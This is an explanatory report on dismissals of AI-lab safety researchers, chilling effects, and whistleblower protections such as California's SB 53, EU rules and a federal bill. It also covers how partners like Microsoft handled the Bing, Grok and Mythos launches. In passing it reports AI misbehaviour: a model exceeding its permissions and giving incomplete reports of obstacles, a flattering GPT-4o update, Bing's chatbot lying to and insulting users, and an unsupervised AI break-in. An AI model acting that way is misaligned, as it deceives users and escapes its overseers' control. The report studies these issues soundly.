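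The dismissals of 2026 look a lot like this one. OpenAI again objected to contact with outside researchers, and Balesni again answered that he had removed the secrets first. OpenAI may be enforcing a strict rule that its safety researchers keep underestimating, or it may be applying the rule mainly to critics. Either way, clearer written rules would have helped, because employees could have known what they were allowed to share and the company would have found it harder to single out one person.

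#### Benjamin De Kraker

In February 2025, shortly before xAI launched Grok 3, De Kraker posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding. He placed Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and marked its position as provisional. He says xAI told him that the post revealed confidential information and that he would lose his job unless he deleted it. De Kraker replied that Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public. He resigned instead of deleting the post.

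xAI doesn't seem to have published its own account. A company has a fair reason to stop employees from discussing a product before launch, particularly if readers might think they have inside knowledge of its test results. But De Kraker was expressing a mild opinion, and he made no claim that the model was dangerous. If he described the threat accurately, a colleague with a serious safety concern had good reason to expect trouble for posting it.

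#### Ryan Beiermeister

Beiermeister was a vice-president for product policy at OpenAI. The company planned an adult mode that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, she told colleagues that the mode could harm users, that OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content were not good enough, and that the company could not reliably keep adult material away from teenagers.

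OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Her objection and the stated reason for her dismissal have no obvious connection, so outsiders cannot use one to judge the other. In Aschenbrenner's case, they could at least ask whether sharing the document was reasonable. In hers, they would need to know what happened between her and her colleague, which a company has strong reason to keep private.

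The reason a company gives for punishing an employee is weak evidence in all of these disputes, because a company that was retaliating would also give a respectable reason. The evidence is stronger if the company can show that it also punished employees who did the same thing but hadn't criticised anyone.

### How a chilling effect works

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment stops people from doing things that nobody meant to forbid. The term is best known from American free-speech law, where judges worry that people who can't tell what a vague law prohibits will also avoid speech it allows. Similarly, if a company dismisses a critic and her colleagues can't tell which of her actions it punished, their safest choice is to avoid all of them.

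Suppose an employee argues against risky designs in meetings, posts her worries on X, speaks to an auditor, uses disappearing messages and shows edited drafts to outside researchers. Her company fires a colleague who did all five. It fired him for only one of them, but she doesn't know which, and she will stop doing anything that has more than a 5% chance of getting her fired. If the company tells her the reason was the disappearing messages, she turns them off and keeps doing the other four. If it doesn't tell her the reason and all five seem equally likely, each has a 20% chance, so she stops all five.

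OpenAI has repeatedly said that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. An employee who believes this should feel safer arguing in meetings than messaging someone on Signal. But as thezvi points out, OpenAI would say it welcomes open debate whether or not it did. A company can reassure its staff better by doing something that a company hostile to critics would avoid, such as publishing clear rules that protect contact with auditors or promoting someone who opposed a launch.

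Colleagues who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three may become more cautious, even if the reasons were excellent. Wang expected them to conclude, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". A company therefore has a reason to explain even a justified dismissal, at least to its own staff.

There is little direct evidence of how much the dismissals discouraged OpenAI employees from speaking up. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but this is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that his dismissal did damage. thezvi noticed that people at OpenAI were not commenting publicly on the case. They may have been afraid, following legal advice, or aware of facts that outsiders lacked.

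The Axios report of late November shows that some staff kept talking to reporters, but anonymously. Some may have moved their dissent from signed posts to anonymous interviews out of fear, which would make it harder for outsiders to check and for managers to answer. No survey of staff from before and after the dismissals seems to exist.

### The company's side

AI companies have valuable secrets to protect. The Free Press Journal reports that police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms a few weeks before the dismissals became public. The internal design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and even a well-meaning employee can reveal too much of it. When Anthropic gave METR broad access to its systems, it told employees to share information but made exceptions for model architectures, among other things, because it considered the risk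 of a leak too high.

Secrecy can also improve safety. Pachocki was worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. If a new technique makes models both more powerful and harder to monitor, a leak could lead every competitor to copy it, so a researcher who opposes such designs and a manager who wants to protect the company's lead should both want to keep the technique secret.

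Disappearing messages make a suspected leak harder to investigate because the employer can't read what has been deleted. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice", and he has a point, since a thief who steals the phone can't read deleted messages either. Deleted messages aren't proof of wrongdoing, but the employee can no longer use them to show that she did nothing wrong. A company could reasonably forbid disappearing messages for work, but it would need to make that rule clear before punishing anyone for breaking it.

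Privacy can also stop a company from defending itself. A public explanation might expose a colleague who complained, reveal the leaked secret or lead to a defamation claim. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, so its silence isn't an admission that it has no case. Even thezvi, who is mostly sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that legal, ethical and practical obstacles can keep a company from saying more.

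Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding an explanation from the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. The company might fear that a written explanation would end up in a lawsuit or show a suspected leaker what investigators know. Those risks justify careful wording, but an employee who gets no explanation can't answer the charge.

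A company may also have learned that giving specific reasons doesn't help it. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him specifically what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. Critics can attack a specific reason but can only be suspicious of a vague one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the wider view that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

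One remedy would be to have an independent reviewer examine the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of letting the companies regulate themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he isn't neutral, but OpenAI would also gain from an outside review if its evidence is as strong as the company suggests.

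### How often do whistleblowers suffer?

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The best-known figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from cases of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the financial markets regulator did.

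Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. That percentage is based on few people. Even if the 17% applied to all 216 cases, that would be only about 37 employees, including some who stayed anonymous and so aren't counted in the 82%.

The harm is also often self-reported. An employee who loses her job after reporting fraud has a reason to blame the report, while her employer has a reason to blame her performance. The researchers could record such claims but usually could not establish why the employee lost her job.

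The sample probably contains too many people who suffered. If a manager thanks an employee for reporting a problem and fixes it, the case never becomes a public fraud and the study doesn't include her. Some people may also go public because they have already lost their jobs and have less to fear. But the study can't count anyone who stayed silent after seeing what happened to a colleague.

The 82% figure is good evidence that named whistleblowers in major fraud cases often report serious consequences, but it doesn't measure the chance that an employee at a frontier lab will lose her job for telling her manager that a launch should wait. She is usually arguing about an uncertain risk rather than accusing anyone of a crime, which her manager may find easier to forgive.

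### Companies that put up with their critics

A list of famous disputes makes companies look less tolerant than they are, because dismissals make news and cases where a critic keeps her job usually don't. Anthropic, for example, kept Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks after they publicly supported Coxon's warning. However, their criticism matched what their chief executive was saying about the pace of AI, and neither man asked Anthropic to withdraw a particular model.

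OpenAI also tolerated a lot of public criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Hundreds of their colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company endorsed, so Wang is unlikely to have been dismissed just for signing it.

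This record supports OpenAI's claim that it didn't punish people just for speaking. It doesn't settle the case, because the three also worked closely with outsiders who could investigate the company. A manager may tolerate a harsh post on X but not an employee who helps an outsider find evidence for its claims.

Two disputes at Google show that the form of a protest can affect how a company responds. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the American military analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting work. The organisers said some had taken no part and called the dismissals retaliation. Both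 disputes were about contracts, not the release of a model.

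## What do law and company policy protect?

An employee who tells someone about a dangerous model may be breaking her contract. Whether the law protects her depends on what she reports, whom she tells and where she works. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but a lab can often release a dangerous model legally. *A Right to Warn* criticized this gap in 2024.

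The older laws fit finance better than AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that Congress wrote them after disasters. Fraud at the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. An accountant who finds false figures knows which law her company has broken, but a researcher who finds that a model is good at deceiving its testers may not be able to name one. Another federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only those made by government employees.

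### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects a "covered employee" who reports a danger even if nobody has broken a law. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some thefts of a model. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger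 to public health or safety, but the belief doesn't have to be correct.

It isn't clear how many people count as covered employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since that job includes preventing model theft. A narrow reading might include only the few people who test for catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an employee covered only under the broad reading can't be sure that the law protects her.

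Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to her manager, to a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, to California's attorney general or to a "federal authority". She can go to any of them first. The company may not punish her or enforce a contract that forbids the report. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. If so, an OpenAI employee who privately answered the House Democrats' questions about the company's safety record might not have the law's protection.

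#### Which dangers qualify

The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's copy defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI notes that a cyberattack doesn't qualify under the second category if a person directs the model to commit it, however large the attack is. A risk of 49 deaths also seems not to qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in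 separate incidents may not either.

Few of the launches that employees are known to have contested would qualify under these definitions. Bard gave dangerous advice about flying and diving, but the definitions don't list that kind of chatbot advice. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users could have hurt many people, but one at a time rather than in a single incident. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions, which arguably counts as evading a user's control, but an employee would also have needed reason to expect a very large loss from a single incident.

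The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. An AI system attacked a real company without meaningful supervision, which is the kind of incident the law covers. But to be protected, an employee who had warned about it beforehand would have needed reason to think that the danger could reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues use the break-in to argue that a worried employee should be able to alert the government safely without having to identify a broken law or wait for a catastrophe.

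#### Breaking the company's own rules

SB 53 also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53 itself, and this protection may help them more. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it launches a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

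These rules turn a company's promises about launches into legal duties. If a company launches a model without a safeguard that its framework requires, an employee can report the breach without having to argue about how dangerous the model is. She doesn't need to be a covered employee to do this, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reasonably believes that her employer has broken a law. She can tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, or give evidence to a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing.

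But the company writes the framework and can remove a safeguard from it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee can't report a breach of a rule the company never wrote, so this route would not have helped someone who objected to GPT-6.2's incomplete reports of obstacles.

### What happens after a report

A large frontier developer must give covered employees an internal way to report anonymously. It must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

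Monthly updates work better for ordinary compliance problems than for model launches. OpenAI gave testers one week with GPT-4o, and it released Astra less than four weeks after warning that the model might be at the Critical level. An evaluator who filed a report at the start of either period might not have received a first update until after the launch, and the board might have heard even later. SB 53 doesn't require a company to delay a release until it has finished investigating a report.

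Anonymity may also be weak. If only the safety team can use the channel and only three people ran a particular test, the company can probably guess who reported the result. LawAI says the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person. An employee can use the channel if she honestly believes there is a serious danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with a vague sense that a model is "off" could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and fired, and have no claim under SB 53.

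If a report to the state describes a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act. LawAI thinks both that office and California's Office of Emergency Services need more specialist expertise. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI in November shows that the office is willing to sue a frontier lab, but that case alleges broken laws.

#### Who has to prove what

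SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason.

Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator a month after she reports a danger, and says her work was often late. The judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the report played a part in the dismissal, which is enough to prove her side of the test. The judge also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her for late work even without the report. That would be enough to win most civil disputes, but the company must provide "clear and convincing" evidence, which requires a probability well above 50%, so it loses.

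This rule matters most in disputes where outsiders can't tell whether a company punished an employee for criticizing it or for breaking its rules, because it makes the company bear most of the uncertainty. It also gives managers a reason to record an employee's faults when they occur instead of looking for them after she complains.

A court can order the company to hold off while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from using their rights. It can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. The official fine is a much weaker deterrent than a lawsuit by the employee, which could cost the company far more. According to LawAI, the fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes.

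The law also requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending them one every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law but gives it credit for this requirement.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models that takes effect in January 2027, doesn't seem to add its own protection for staff. New York has less need for such protection than California because its general whistleblower law already covers contractors as well as employees, and applies to substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Employees normally have to try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger and some other cases.

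Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, but employees there don't have to rely on it. Since 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to the public. A safety researcher in Chicago or New York can therefore have broader protection than one in San Francisco, where most of the industry is.

### Going to the securities regulator

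The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling its staff about a possible breach of securities law. The rule, 21F-17, explicitly mentions confidentiality agreements. A company can break the rule by having employees sign a contract that impedes such reports, even if it never enforces the contract. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

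In July 2024, two months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, whistleblowers alleged that the company's contracts made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, which the Washington Post published, they asked the agency to investigate, fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and require it to tell staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to the changes it had already made to its exit papers.

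No public enforcement action is known to have followed the complaint. The SEC investigates in private and doesn't usually announce when it drops a case, so the lack of one doesn't mean the contracts were lawful. The complaint reached Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced a bill on AI whistleblowers the next year.

The SEC can help an employee who doubts a launch only if she can connect her doubt to investors. If a lab tells shareholders that a model passed its safety tests, an employee who knows it failed may have a securities violation to report. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of large penalties, which could partly make up for lost equity. If the company describes a dangerous model accurately, she has nothing to report to the SEC. Now that Anthropic is listed and makes regular statements to shareholders, its employees probably have more chances to use this route.

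### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also protects people who report broken laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which makes more conduct illegal than American law does. A company whose general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" has to assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. An employee who thinks her company is about to launch a model without dealing with a serious danger can therefore often report it for breaking the law. To be protected, she needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true.

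The directive also protects more people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which LawAI thinks could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. A researcher there who is willing to risk her own job might still not report a concern if doing so could endanger her husband's job.

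In some circumstances, the directive also protects people who go to the press. An employee is protected if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted within the time limit, usually three months. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would probably ignore her or expose her to retaliation. Many launches take less than three months, so an employee who wants to stop one by going public would usually need to rely on imminent danger.

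The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can send encrypted reports in any official EU language, and can answer the office's questions while staying anonymous. An employee in California can use the tool, but she may find it hard to enforce a European right if her company dismisses her. The EU's whistleblower directive is most useful to staff at the labs' European offices, and national laws decide many of its details.

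### The federal bill

Congress has considered a broader law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the committee that handles labour law. It had not become law by the start of December 2026.

The U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the United States. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a manager or a colleague with authority to act. No contract could take away these rights or force a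 person into private arbitration first.

The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, so many more doubts about a model could qualify. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a catastrophe when interpreting the same phrase in federal law. But the bill refers to a failure to respond to a danger, whereas SB 53 refers to the danger itself. An evaluator who tells her manager about a problem she has just found has not yet seen anyone fail to respond. A court might protect her anyway, since it would make little sense to protect only her second warning, but Congress could remove the doubt with a few words.

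An employee who won her case would get her job back, with the seniority she would have had, and twice her lost pay with interest. If she had earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, that would be $900,000 before interest. The bill also provides for other damages but doesn't mention shares. Those that should have vested while she was away could be worth more to her than the doubled pay, and it's unclear whether a court would restore them.

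*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the bill's original text already covered them. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley then tried in late September to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

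Time is short, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the defence bill at the end of November. Democrats, who will control both houses from January, have promised more oversight of AI companies but have not said that this bill will come first.

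Congress could also weaken the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on the most powerful models, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress replaced all of SB 53 without passing its own whistleblower protection, employees in California could lose the right to report a danger that breaks no law. Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors has been reworking it to override only weaker state laws.

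### Three people with the same doubt

The table covers three hypothetical people at a large lab in San Francisco who all believe that an unreleased model would give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It shows whether SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law would protect them from retaliation.

| | Telling a manager | Telling the attorney general | Telling an outside evaluator | Telling a journalist |
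|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes, for the danger or a broken law | Yes, for the danger or a broken law | No | No |
| Marketing employee | Only for a broken law | Only for a broken law | No | No |
| Contractor | No | No | No | No |

The safety evaluator ran the tests, so she is almost certainly a covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief. Her manager is probably the best person to tell first, because he can order more tests before the launch. She should tell him in writing, since she may later have to prove that the company knew about her report when it dismissed her. If he ignores her, she can go to the attorney general, who can demand answers but may need months to understand the evidence.

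An outside evaluator would understand the test results at once, but isn't on SB 53's list of permitted recipients. OpenAI allows some employees to speak freely to the outside evaluators it has let in, but it could withdraw that permission. Its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 shows the danger of relying on the company's permission. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes the company as saying they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A journalist could put the most pressure on the lab but can't protect an in-house evaluator's job, and she would have no right under either law to give him the test results.

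The marketing employee heard about the danger from a friend. She isn't responsible for safety incidents, so neither law protects her if she only tells her manager that the model is dangerous. But suppose the company asks her to write that outside experts found no serious risk, and she has seen an email showing that they did. She could then reasonably believe that publishing the claim would break SB 53, which forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company publishes it, she can safely report it to her manager or the attorney general. She may be better placed to notice this breach than the evaluator, who might never read the advertisement.

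The contractor got the same result as the evaluator during six weeks of red-teaming. If the lab ends his contract because he spoke up, neither law protects him unless he can persuade a court that he was really an employee. Labs often use contractors for this kind of testing, so the gap affects people who are especially likely to find a dangerous ability. He might do best to give his evidence to the evaluator through the lab's normal channels and let her report it, because the law would protect her.

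The federal bill would protect all three if they told a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress that the company was failing to deal with the danger, but not if they told an outside evaluator or a journalist. If they worked at an office in the EU, all three could report a suspected breach of the AI Act, and go to the press if they met the conditions.

### What the companies promise

A company can protect more than the law requires, but employees can rely on a policy only if they know what it covers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after the press exposed its exit agreements. That finding is more than a year old and predates SB 53, so the other companies may have published theirs since. Their safety frameworks and codes of conduct show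 some of what they promise.

OpenAI's policy has one of the broadest scopes. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that any employee can raise a concern about a possible breach or about how the company is applying the framework. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore complain that a test was too rushed, even if it met the rules. The company also has an anonymous hotline. But OpenAI investigates these complaints itself, and the framework doesn't describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

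Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy that staff who used its anonymous reporting channel would not suffer retaliation. The reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helped decide whether to deploy a model, so an employee who thought a launch broke the policy might have been complaining to one of the people who had approved it. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising a way to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to a board member. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop someone from raising safety concerns in public, which goes further than SB 53.

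Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, and Meta's company-wide code both forbid retaliation and let employees report concerns. American law also requires listed companies to have a confidential, anonymous channel for accounting complaints. These rules were not designed for employees who think a lawful model should not be released, and a general compliance officer may not know what to do with the results of a model's biology test.

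xAI's 2025 risk framework says that employees can take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. "Imminent" is a demanding word for a doubt about a launch, since most of the feared harms would come weeks or years later, if at all.

None of these documents seems to offer an independent appeal, which is probably their most important weakness. If a company investigates an employee's complaint and rejects it, she has to accept the decision or go to a regulator. An outside reviewer with access to the test results could settle many disputes before they reached a regulator.

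European rules may make companies' whistleblower policies more alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign. The code's signs of a healthy company include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not the risks are illegal.

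### Trade secrets and bad faith

Companies can fairly object that wide whistleblower protection would put their secrets at risk. An employee who reports a dangerous ability may have to explain how the model works, and a regulator's computers may be easier to break into than a lab's. SB 53 limits this risk by allowing reports only to a few recipients. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a competitor can't use that law to get a copy. The attorney general may pass a report to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security.

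Federal trade-secret law also protects employees and contractors from liability if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. So the contractor in the example could lose his work but might avoid a trade-secret lawsuit. This protection would not apply if he suspected a danger but no violation of the law.

An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also abuse these laws by reporting a danger so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. The requirement of reasonable cause rules out invented dangers, and SB 53 lets a company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct even while a temporary court order protects her. The EU also requires its member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. But because a company must have clear and convincing evidence, some employees who deserved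 dismissal will probably keep their jobs or win money. A weaker standard would spare companies some of those cases but would leave more honest critics without a remedy.

The short list of recipients addresses the worry about secrets well, but it leaves out the people best able to judge a technical warning. California or Congress could add approved outside evaluators to the list, provided they protect trade secrets as a regulator must. The evaluators already inside OpenAI see some of its most sensitive material, so letting any employee speak to them would probably add little risk.

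## How do partner companies and investors respond?

Whistleblower laws protect people, so a company that doubts another company's model has to rely on its contract and its bargaining power.

### What partners give and get

Partners pay a lab for its models, resell them, test them or lend their names to a launch. In return they may get a model weeks before their competitors, a share of the revenue or a lower price. One company can do several of these at once. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was licensing its models for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows. But according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times, only a few Microsoft teams could see the models' code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of the company could only use the models, as other customers did.

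The public hears from partners mainly through quotations in launch announcements. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 in May 2025 included praise from several software companies. Cursor called one of the models state of the art for coding, and GitHub said it planned to use another in its new coding agent. GitHub's comment is better evidence of its opinion, because GitHub was about to put the model into a product its customers pay for.

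A lab chooses which partner comments to publish, so the comments reveal little about how many partners liked the model. Suppose 50 companies try a model before launch, and 20 like it, 20 are indifferent and ten think it isn't ready. The lab publishes ten enthusiastic comments. It could still publish ten if only 12 companies liked the model and 30 thought it wasn't ready. Readers would learn more from the number of companies that tried the model and declined to comment, but labs don't normally publish that.

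The lab chooses who gets early access, so a company that criticises one model may expect to wait longer for the next. Nearly all partner quotations in launch announcements are about the model's usefulness. A bank that finds a model good at reading contracts, for example, has no particular reason to know whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

A partner with doubts about a model can object in a private call, add its own filters, delay offering the model, restrict it to a few customers or drop it, all without publicly explaining why. Its contract may forbid it to explain, and it may prefer to keep quiet anyway, since criticism would alarm customers who already use the model. A partner that visibly drops a model may simply have found it slow or expensive. Outsiders therefore probably underestimate how often partners object, but they can't tell by how much.

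### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft released the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, in February 2023, before OpenAI had announced GPT-4. Microsoft (2023) describes the new Bing as running on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, including GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft did not confirm until mid-March that people had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly with the Bing chatbot because it might take time to reduce its inaccurate and strange answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft launched it anyway, and users soon found that it insulted them, lied and sulked, as Business Today (2023) recalled. It also told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft quickly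 limited conversations to five questions each, then spent months making longer ones work.

OpenAI's reported prediction was right, but the company also had commercial reasons for caution, because Bing was about to compete with ChatGPT. The Journal also reported that Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch a few months earlier. Each company seems to have noticed the risks of the other's product more readily than those of its own.

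The Decoder argued that the Bing launch contradicted Microsoft's published AI principles, which call for a well-prepared society and clear rules. It also gave an argument for the launch, that large models can benefit society only if companies develop them together with society. Microsoft could add that it reduced the worst behaviour within days. But it could have learned much of what it learned from the launch in a smaller trial.

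#### The test in India

The chatbot had an earlier trial, and Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered it months before the launch. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them on several models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the Indian test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but corrected this after the Times published its article. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know they were trying GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

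Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 may still be true of the main launch in February. But a joint board can review only what the partners bring to it. No report says OpenAI penalised Microsoft for skipping the review. Penalising Microsoft would have been hard, because OpenAI depended on it for money and computers.

### Grok on Azure

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Within a week, Microsoft announced that its cloud service, Azure, would host Grok 3, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke to Elon Musk by video at the company's developer conference. Microsoft presented the deal as a way to give customers more choice. TechCrunch noted that Azure's version was more restricted than the one on Musk's social network,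 X.

In July, xAI launched Grok 4 in the same week that Grok published posts praising Hitler. xAI apologised for the posts. Microsoft kept hosting the Grok models it already had but was slower to offer Grok 4. The Verge reported that Microsoft tested the model for weeks and at first offered it only to selected customers. Microsoft opened general access in late September, more than two months after xAI's launch, with Azure's content filters.

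Microsoft did not publicly criticize xAI, so its support would have looked uninterrupted to anyone relying on its statements. The delay suggests that some people at Microsoft had doubts, though cloud hosts often take a few weeks to add a model. Microsoft's filters may have made Grok safer for businesses that used it through Azure. If Microsoft had refused to host Grok, those businesses could have bought it from xAI without the filters. But Microsoft's name helped make xAI look like a normal supplier when xAI had published very little about how it tested its models.

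### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

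In their quotations, the partners supported keeping the model from the public, which is unusual for a launch. Cisco's security chief said AI had crossed a threshold that made it more urgent to protect critical infrastructure. He may well have been right, but Cisco and two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so an alarming new threat is good for their business. All the partners also got a head start over companies that Anthropic left out.

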